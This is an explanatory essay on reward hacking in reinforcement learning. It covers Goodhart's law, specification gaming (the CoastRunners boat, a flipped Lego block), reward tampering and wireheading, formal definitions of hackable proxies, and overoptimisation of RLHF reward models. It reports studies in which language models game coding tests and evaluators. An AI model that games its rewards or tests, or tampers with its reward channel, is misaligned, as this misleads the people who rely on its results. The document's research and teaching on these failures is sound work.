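# How Reward Signals Mislead Learners: From Gamed Proxies to Corrupted Reporters

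## Rewards, proxies and the sources that report them

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that grades the result, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that brings higher numbers. Engineers use this method to train game-playing programs and robots. They also use it to train the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, with grades from human raters or automatic tests. The grade comes from a source such as a game's scoring code, a sensor, a person or another program. When that source gives the wrong grade, the program can become very good at the wrong behaviour.

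A cleaning robot that learns from rewards is an example of an *agent*, or *learner*. At each moment it is in some *state*, which includes where it is, how full its bag is and which rooms are dirty. It picks an *action*, such as driving to the kitchen or switching on the vacuum. The world then moves to a new state, and the robot receives a *reward*, which is a number. The robot's *policy* is the rule for choosing its next action based on what has happened so far. Training usually begins with a poor policy, sometimes a random one. The robot tries different actions, and the training algorithm makes those that came before high rewards more likely and the others less likely.

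Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward over time. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, write this total as a discounted sum. The reward at step k is multiplied by γ^k, where γ is a fraction below one, so a reward soon is worth more than the same reward later. The formula has no term for whether the house is clean.

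### From intent to observed reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) uses separate symbols for two quantities that are easy to confuse. The *true reward* is how good an outcome is by the designers' intent, whether or not anyone measures it. The *observed reward* is the number the learner receives. A *proxy* is any measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the true reward. Several steps separate the designers' intent from the observed reward, and each can fail in its own way.

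Designing a reward starts with the intent, and people are often vague about what they want. "Clean", for example, has no one-line definition. Chess is an exception. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that a chess player's preferences fit in one line, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position.

Next, someone writes down a criterion for reward. Suppose the cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dust it picks up. It then scores more points by emptying its bag onto the carpet and vacuuming up the dust again than by leaving a clean floor alone. The best-known real case is a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race.

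A small error in the criterion can do a lot of damage. Van Roy shows this with a world of three states. The learner spends most of its time in a waiting state with reward 0. From there it can move to a stepping stone, where the reward is −1 per step, and then to a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to waiting. The best policy keeps moving. Suppose the designer, knowing that the stepping stone leads somewhere good, assigns it a reward of M/20 instead. If M = 200 and the average wait is 100 steps, a full round takes 102 steps and earns 210 points by the designer's criterion, about 2 per step. Standing still on the stepping stone earns 10 per step. So the learner stands still, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst this world allows. Something similar happened in a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues that Van Roy describes. People compared short clips of the video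 game Montezuma's Revenge, the researchers fitted a reward function to those choices, and the trained policy climbed the ladder on the way to a key and stalled at the top.

A reward can be measured wrongly even when the criterion behind it is sound. Everitt and colleagues imagine a house robot that steps into the shower, where the water short-circuits its reward sensor and the reading jumps to the maximum. Errors can also enter after measurement, when a person or program judges a camera image and gives it a grade. A grading program can contain a bug, and a human supervisor can be fooled by dirt swept under the rug.

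The grade reaches the learner through a channel that is itself part of the world, and an agent that takes control of that channel can send itself the maximum reward whatever the state of the house. This is called *wireheading*. The learner can also misread the signal, even when every earlier step has worked correctly. For example, some systems infer what a supervisor wants by watching what she does. Everitt and colleagues describe one that misreads a single action as a wish to remain in a certain state, and so rates that state far too highly.

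From the learner's side all these failures look alike. A high number arrives, with no mark on it to show which step went wrong.

A *reporter* is any source that gives the learner information about how good an outcome was: a sensor, a rater, a test suite, or a *reward model*, which is a neural network trained on human judgements to score outputs in the humans' place. A *corrupted reporter* is one whose reports differ systematically from the true reward, with no indication to the learner that they do. This can happen without malice or malfunction. The boat game's scoring code ran exactly as its programmers wrote it, but its reports still differed systematically from what the people training the boat wanted. The formal literature usually applies the term to the signal rather than its source, as in "corrupt reward" or "corrupt feedback". Everitt and colleagues define their "reward corruption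 problem" as learning to optimise the true reward from reward data that may be corrupt.

### Goodhart's law

Economists met a version of this problem in the early 1970s, when central banks began to target the money supply. Each bank chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In an encyclopedia entry reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Charles Goodhart, the British economist after whom the law is named, recalls that some breakdown was to be expected after the oil shock, but it struck him that the relationships chosen as targets seemed to have broken down most. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". He meant it as "a humorous, throwaway line". A bibliography from the Reserve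 Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version later, in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

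In a less quoted part of his entry, Goodhart observes that authorities that set a target often have a stake in the figures themselves, because they want to show that they met it. When they notice the people they regulate manipulating the figures, they may ignore it.

Goodhart's law states that a measure fails under pressure, but not how it fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In their basic set-up, a regulator cannot observe its goal G, so it uses an observable proxy M and admits only states in which M is above some threshold.

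*Regressional* Goodhart requires only an imperfect proxy. If the proxy M equals the goal G plus noise, selecting for high M selects for both high G and positive noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.

This one is simple enough to work through. Let the true value of the options average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and let the noise be independent, average zero and have the same standard deviation, both following the normal bell curve. For an option with proxy score M, the expected true value is

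50 + (variance of G ÷ (variance of G + variance of noise)) × (M − 50).

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. The highest scorer out of 100 options will have a proxy score of about 85 on average, 35 points above the mean, and a true value of about 68. Half of its lead is noise. (The best option's true value would average about 75.) With 10,000 options, the winner's score rises to about 104 and its true value to about 77. Searching harder therefore makes the score overstate the true value by more, but it still finds better options. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form to beat, because anyone who knows the two variances can discount the score.

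That reassurance depends on how the noise is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy and finds only a very weak Goodhart's law when the discrepancy is normal. When the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are more likely than equally large goal values, and the measure and goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A crude example shows why. If the numbers above stay the same but one option in a thousand triggers a scoring bug that adds 100 points, a search through 100 options usually misses the bug, and the winner's true value averages about 66. A search through 10,000 almost certainly finds it, and that average drops to about 61.

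*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a high proxy value lies outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy's relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for, so its readings no longer predict the damage. They distinguish two causes. Either the formula was only a rough fit to ordinary conditions, or the world behaves differently past some boundary. In both cases the change can be abrupt, which makes it harder to anticipate than steady regression towards the mean.

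*Causal* Goodhart comes from acting on the proxy rather than only choosing by it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supposes that long answers tend to be good because informative answers are longer. A reward model may then learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and selecting on its score yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify a teacher changing grades as causal Goodhart.

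*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. The standard example, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. Campbell's law, which arguably predates Goodhart's, describes much of the same problem. It holds that the more a social indicator influences decisions, the more people will corrupt it.

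Manheim and Garrabrant write the cobra case as an equation in which the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. A reinforcement learner fits this model well because it has essentially no old goal, so its new goal is just the metric. It also acts on the world, which makes the causal mechanism possible, and it searches far more options than any central bank, which makes the extremal mechanism possible. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the four mechanisms often occur together. In a trained system, it can be hard to tell which of them caused the harm.

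### Gaming, hacking and tampering

Researchers have several names for what the learner does in these situations and do not always agree on them. Van Roy uses *reward hacking* for the predicament of King Midas, whose wish came true exactly as he had worded it. Everitt and colleagues mention the term as another name for wireheading. It is more convenient to use the term broadly, for any gain in observed reward while the true reward falls or stays low.

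Reward hacking includes *specification gaming* and *reward tampering*. In specification gaming, the feedback works as built, but the learner meets the stated criterion without serving its purpose. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) describes it as pursuing the letter of the instructions and not the intent. The robot that re-vacuums its own dust is an example. In reward tampering, the learner changes the process that produces or carries its reward. Everitt and Hutter discuss agents that short-circuit the reward signal and agents that alter their own reward function through actions in the world. They can do the latter because the program runs on a computer that is part of the environment.

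These two categories do not cover everything under the umbrella term. A robot that hides dirt under the rug benefits from the inspector's mistake, but it has not met the criterion "no dirt in the house", and it has not altered the inspector or the channel that carries the inspector's grade. The boundary between the categories is also unclear. Whether the robot in the shower has tampered with its sensor or stumbled on a fault depends on how broadly one reads "changes". None of the definitions requires the learner to intend anything or to know what its designers wanted. It is enough that a policy becomes more likely when it happens to bring in more reward.

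### Why bias is worse than noise

Most reinforcement learning methods cope with noisy rewards. The reward corruption problem is harder, Everitt and colleagues write, because the observed reward may not be an unbiased estimate of the true one. The difference comes down to what averaging can do. Write each report as

observed reward = true reward + bias + noise,

where the noise is drawn afresh each time and averages zero. Over n independent reports about the same outcome, the typical size of the averaged noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The bias does not shrink at all.

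More measurement would have helped a great deal in the selection example above. Averaging four independent readings of each option cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter, which reduces noise's share of the winner's lead from a half to a fifth. Suppose instead that action A has a true reward of 0.6 and action B has 0.5, but the reporter adds 0.2 whenever it grades B. Individual reports have a standard deviation of 1. After 100 reports on each action, the learner's averages are still uncertain by about 0.1, and it might pick either. After 10,000, the uncertainty is down to 0.01, and the extra data has made the learner almost certain of the wrong conclusion, that B is worth 0.7 and so is better than A at 0.6.

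A bias that raised both grades by 0.2 would have done no harm here, because it would not change their ranking. Error that varies between options is harmful because a learner that searches for high grades will tend to choose the options whose grades are most inflated. The learner cannot detect this from further reports by the same source. It needs a second source whose errors affect different options, or some prior knowledge of where the first is reliable.

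## A boat-racing game whose score was the wrong target

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes a program the company had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

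The learner found an isolated lagoon where the boat could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to return just as the targets reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but the learner's average score was still 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The same post also claims, without giving a number, that circling scores more than a player can get by completing the course in the normal way. This claim is sometimes easy to confuse with the 20 percent figure, but it matters more. Beating human players might only mean that the humans had room to improve. If no normal finish can score as much as circling, the score itself favours circling, and a better learning algorithm would not have brought the boat back to the course.

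*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a later post from the AI company DeepMind, calls the points a *shaping reward*, a reward for steps along the way that makes a final goal easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score. The difference affects the remedy, because shaping has a known safe form, called *potential-based*, in which every position has a value and the learner receives the change in that value as it moves. A boat that returns to where it started then gains nothing from the lap. But this only helps if there is also a sound reward for finishing, and OpenAI's post mentions none.

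### A catalogue of loopholes

Krakovna and colleagues keep a list of such cases, which had around 60 entries by April 2020. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which announced the list, describes the category as somewhat vague and limits it to behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution. The list includes the boat race and a 2017 experiment in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. Picking up and placing a block is hard, so the arm flipped the red block over, which left its bottom face on top.

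Other entries depend on faults in a simulator. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The real world has no simulator bugs, but Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bug is incidental, and that the designer's mistake was a false assumption about the physics. The designer of a real traffic system could make the same mistake by assuming that the routing software has no security holes.

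The list also covers evolutionary algorithms, which start from many candidate designs and repeatedly keep and vary the ones that score best. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2002 case in which this selection was enough to produce a loophole. An evolved circuit picked up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers instead of building its own oscillator.

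None of this is a failure if the only aim is to test whether an algorithm can maximise a given number. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a researcher testing algorithms on Atari games may be pleased to see one exploit a loophole. They put the flipped block on a spectrum with Move 37, the AlphaGo move that surprised human experts and proved pivotal in the program's second Go game against Lee Sedol. They say there is no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. AlphaGo's reward, however, matched what its designers wanted.

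A collection like this shows that loopholes are varied but not how common they are, because it contains only cases that someone noticed and thought worth reporting. Krakovna and colleagues predict from it that correct specification could matter more as algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

### Which proxies are safe to optimise

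Skalse and colleagues offered the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy is *hackable*, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*. Two simple kinds of proxy are unhackable. A *trivial* proxy gives every policy the same value, and an *equivalent* proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The interesting question is whether any other proxies are unhackable.

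Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 in true reward. For now, the robot follows a fixed plan and either cleans a room or doesn't. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, it is unhackable because it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

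Small changes in the true reward can also make a proxy unsafe. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, and the proxy assigns 1 to each. This proxy is safe. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (true value 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true value 3).

So useful simplifications exist for fixed plans, but not once the learner may also act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if the two are equivalent or at least one is trivial.

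The boat gives the simplest illustration. Suppose a race has two outcomes, finishing (true reward 1) and circling (true reward 0), and a policy is just the probability p of finishing. Its true reward is p. If a proxy pays f for finishing and c for circling, the policy's proxy reward is

c + p(f − c).

This is a straight line in p. If f is greater than c, the line rises and the proxy ranks every policy correctly. If f equals c, the line is flat and the proxy is trivial. If f is less than c, as in CoastRunners, every improvement in the proxy makes the true reward worse.

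With three outcomes, a proxy that misses some differences in true reward can be unhackable when each policy's outcome is certain, but hackable when chance is involved. Suppose the true reward is 2 for winning, 1 for finishing without a win and 0 for circling the lagoon, while the proxy pays 1 for a win and nothing otherwise. Among three policies that each produce one outcome for certain, this proxy is unhackable. It gives finishing without a win and circling the same score, but never scores a worse outcome above a better one. Now suppose policy X wins 20 percent of the time and otherwise circles, while policy Y wins 10 percent of the time and otherwise finishes without a win. X scores 0.2 on the proxy and Y scores 0.1, yet their true rewards are 0.4 and 1.1. A learner that switches from Y to X wins slightly more often but loses its 90 percent chance of finishing without a win, which the proxy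 doesn't reward.

The general proof works the same way. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each reward function therefore has a direction in which it rises fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) recovers the theorem with an argument of this kind, while studying the related problem of planning with a faulty model of the environment. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because those sets still leave room for a small change in any direction.

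Restricting the learner to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues show that, for any true reward, such a list has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. Two policies always fail this condition, so the two-outcome boat race has no such proxy, even without chance. Three or more policies that meet the condition do have one, but a designer who is unsure of the true reward cannot know which proxy it is.

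*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) goes further and proves that a proxy is unhackable on a set of two policies, the policy optimal for the proxy and a reference policy. If the optimised policy beats the reference on the proxy, it earns at least as much true reward. This comparison may be the one that matters most to someone deciding whether to replace an existing system.

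Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definition "arguably too strict". It is symmetric, so a proxy counts as hackable even if the only misranked policies are ones that a learner would almost never find. They give the example of a dishwashing robot that could, in principle, solve climate change. That policy would have a low proxy reward and a high true reward, and is hardly a worry. The definition also treats a tiny misranking the same as a disastrous one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and looks for one that first requires the proxy to be reasonable. It argues that "hacking" may be the wrong word when a useless measure leads to useless behaviour.

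Skalse and colleagues also stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking. Their theorem establishes that a bad step exists, but whether training takes that step has to be tested by experiment.

### When learners become more capable

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of faulty proxies. They wrote nine of them for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights, while others measured a different quantity or measured the right one in too few places. The researchers trained learners on each proxy, changed the size of the neural network by factors of 100 to 10,000, and scored the results by the true reward.

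The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size, as the behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops *phase transitions*.

In the clearest example, a highway with an on-ramp, the goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little, while larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting, so average speed rose, but average commute time rose too because the people on the ramp were stuck. In the epidemic task, the proxy left out political cost, and a larger network imposed restrictions much earlier, before the public could see signs of infection.

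Choosing a proxy that correlates well with the true reward does not reliably prevent such failures. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation and found it strongly positive in most cases, but hacking still occurred. Only the highway proxy just described had a negative correlation.

Greater capability did not always lead to more reward hacking. In Riverraid, making the network larger did no harm under a faulty proxy, but training longer on one such proxy eventually lowered the true reward. The diabetes result depends on whose interests define the true reward. The larger network reduced the patient's medical risk, but Pan and colleagues count it as worse because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits. They chose that true reward to represent a patient with little money. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might prefer the larger network.

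These were small networks trained for one task each. In 2026 researchers tested the same relation in large language models, with mixed results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair the trained model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases from 32 to 170 percent. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports something closer to a phase transition in one coding environment, where hacking appeared only above a certain model size and only in models that showed some grasp of how the evaluator worked when questioned directly. That grasp did not always lead to hacking. In a comparison of model families, one version of Llama 3 scored highest on it but hacked less than the other instruction-trained models.

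Two other experiments had the opposite result. *SpecBench* (2026) compares a coding agent's results on tests it can see with its results on hidden tests, and finds smaller gaps in stronger models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies model size and reward quality. Its lowest hacking rate, 11.9 percent, came from a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) trained on clean data with an improved reward. The rate was 25.5 percent for a model with 2 billion parameters and the same reward, and 18.3 percent for the larger model without the improved reward. Neither experiment found a model size at which hacking stopped.

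These findings are compatible, because "more capable" covers different changes. A stronger coding model may pass the visible tests by writing a program that really works, while a weaker one can only produce something that fits the tests. In the highway task, greater ability opened up a loophole that scored higher than doing the job properly. Further training on a faulty reward is also a different change, which pushes the model towards whatever that reward favours. Whether greater capability helps or hurts probably depends on whether it makes the intended solution or the loophole easier to reach. Pan and colleagues' results support a warning that true reward can drop suddenly, but they do not establish that it generally falls as models improve.

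That drop may not appear in the proxy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tracks true reward separately from the proxy while language models train. When cheating began, true reward levelled off in two of the models and fell in two others.

### Checking the finish

Ten copies of the CoastRunners scorer, or ten people counting the targets by hand, would have produced the same score, so recounting could not have revealed the error. To find it, someone had to compare what the boat did with what the researchers wanted.

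Test environments can have such a comparison built in. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a set of small grid-based tasks. Those designed to study faulty specifications have both a visible reward and a performance function, which measures the true reward and is hidden from the learner. Two standard learning algorithms optimised the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the performance function.

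Outside a test environment, the true reward may be available only occasionally or never. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without it. They gave each detector one policy that people had verified as acceptable, and the detector flagged others whose actions differed too much from it. Each detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50 percent. An unusual policy can be a good one, as Move 37 shows, so unusual behaviour is at best a reason to look more closely.

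OpenAI suggested in its post that a very small amount of human feedback on whole episodes might have stopped the boat from circling. For this game, even recording whether the boat crossed the finish line would have revealed the problem.

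## A learned reward model that is optimised too far

Human feedback of the kind OpenAI suggested for the boat race takes time and money, and reinforcement learning needs a grade for every answer a language model tries. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgements and train a reward model on them to grade the rest. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The reward is still a proxy, but nobody wrote it by hand, and its errors come from whatever the reward model failed to learn.

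The judgements are usually comparisons. A rater sees a prompt with two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The reward model, typically a language model with an extra output for a single number r, scores both. A standard assumption called the *Bradley–Terry model* turns the difference in scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that the rater picks A is 73 percent. With a lead of two points, it is 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change the predictions. The comparisons cover only the kinds of answer that raters saw, so they don't determine how the network should score an answer unlike any of them.

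Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model generates n answers to each prompt, and developers keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which best-of-n sampling does not.

### A stand-in for the human raters

*Overoptimisation* happens when further optimisation of a proxy lowers the true reward. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of comparisons, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used a model instead. They defined the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, which they called the *gold* reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller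 proxies, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised answers against each proxy while recording both its score and the gold score.

The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing.

To say when this happens, we need a measure of how far optimisation has moved the policy. Gao and colleagues used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For each answer, we divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the starting policy, then take the natural logarithm. The KL is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero if the policies are identical. An answer that has become ten times as likely has a logarithm of about 2.3.

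If d is the square root of the KL, and the gold score starts at zero, the measurements closely follow two curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how much each step away from the start helps, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Each method has its own fitted values. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They are less sure of the other curve near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

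Each peak lies where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold score of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold score of β times that distance. Best-of-n loses the whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning loses it at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

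For best-of-n, KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which makes it easy to try some numbers. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.3, the curve gives:

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The benefit of picking the best of n answers peaks near n = 43, but most of it comes by n = 16. Picking the best of 1,000 is about as good as picking the best of five.

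Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation proceeds, the answers become less like those in the comparisons, and the proxy's score becomes a less reliable measure of their quality. Bell-shaped noise like that in the basketball example cannot explain the fall in gold score, because under it a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold score.

KL divergence does not measure optimisation equally well for every method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, and its gold score peaked higher.

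### More data and larger proxies

Larger proxies led to less overoptimisation. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxies grew. A lower β makes the peak higher and later. In the best-of-n example, cutting β from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak from n = 43 to about n = 147 and raise it from 0.83 to 1.

More comparisons helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, whereas going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect from the highway experiment. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The researchers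 tried only these two sizes.

They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true value of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, so the data can reveal nothing about any others. The gain in true reward is then at most

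σ√(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The first term in the minimum limits the gain by distance, which accounts for the square-root rise at the start of the earlier curves. The second limits it by data. Beyond a KL of roughly ln(pM), more optimisation has nothing left to work with and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise that limit by only 2.3.

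To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied M from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40 percent over that range. The pattern held when they added enough random noise to flip a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, though, ln M without the square root fitted about as well. They selected and reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a new one.

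Developers can also collect new comparisons during training, on the answers the policy has started to give. Gao and colleagues worked out what this might be worth under reinforcement learning. If the total distance d consists of k equal stretches, each with a fresh reward model that has the same α and β, the gold score becomes

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The gain from using k rounds instead of one is βd ln k, which offsets part of the β term and leaves α unchanged. This result was calculated from the fitted curve and was not checked by experiment, and it must fail for very large k.

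Training methods that skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

None of these experiments captures errors by human raters, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. A human rater may choose the answer that only appears better, so a real reward model can fail even when it predicts its raters perfectly.

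### Penalties for moving too far

The usual remedy for overoptimisation is to subtract a penalty, so that the policy maximises

expected proxy reward − λ × KL,

where λ sets the penalty's strength. This keeps the policy close to answers like those in the comparisons, where the reward model is more likely to be right.

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, though they caution that this result may depend on their settings. The penalty looks better in *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. In their RLHF experiment, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. The two papers' results don't conflict, because stopping early would also have avoided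 the collapse. The 16.81 is also the best result from several penalty strengths, and a developer without access to the true reward could not have chosen the strength that way.

A KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy reward has enormous errors on a few answers. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the proxy reward as true value plus error. They prove that when the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, a policy can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no more true value than the starting policy.

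A policy can raise its average proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy by very rarely giving answers that the reward model hugely overrates. Suppose that under the starting policy, the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t³. A new policy behaves as before 99 percent of the time, and 1 percent of the time gives an answer overrated by more than 1,000. This raises the average proxy reward by about 15, at a KL divergence from the starting policy of about 0.15. Another policy gives an answer overrated by more than 1,000,000 once in 100,000 times. This also raises the average by about 15, but at a KL of only about 0.0003. If proxy rewards followed a bell curve, a KL of 0.0003 could raise their average by no more than about 0.02 standard deviations.

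Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Both models' scores for 16,000 answers from a chat model looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random text. The larger model's scores for random text were harder to interpret. A targeted search for high-scoring text found no exploit that would raise the average reward much at a small KL divergence. Using the search's best result 1 percent of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out a rare disaster, but it makes the heavy-tailed explanation less likely for these models.

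Kwa and colleagues also prove that light-tailed errors do no lasting harm if they are independent of true value, which makes the fall in OpenAI's gold scores puzzling. They think the errors probably depend on true value, although OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails. The problem can occur even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. For example, a proxy might be exact for very good and very bad answers but have large random errors for middling ones. If those errors are large enough, the highest scores will come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors.

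Laidlaw and colleagues prefer a different penalty. In *Correlated Proxies* they count a reward as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions of a starting policy. Hacking occurs if optimising it produces a policy with less true reward than the starting one. From this they derive a guarantee:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

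Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the starting policy. The *chi-squared divergence* χ² is based on the ratio of each state-action pair's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy. It equals the average of this ratio over the new policy's behaviour, minus one. If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.19. Once χ² passes about 2.8, the same proxy gain no longer guarantees any increase in the true reward.

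An answer that has become 1,000 times as likely adds 999 to this average but only 6.9 to the KL average, so the chi-squared penalty punishes strange answers much more heavily. In the RLHF experiment, training with the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, compared with 16.81 for the KL penalty. That improvement is small compared with the benefit of using either penalty.

What the penalty applies to can matter more. In a simulation of insulin dosing, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, small changes in each dose added up to large changes in blood glucose. With a KL penalty on the doses alone, the true reward was −73,400, slightly below the starting policy's −72,600. A chi-squared penalty on the patient's states and doses together raised it to −47,600. For a chatbot that answers a single prompt, penalising actions alone is equivalent to penalising states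 and actions together, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to diverge for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

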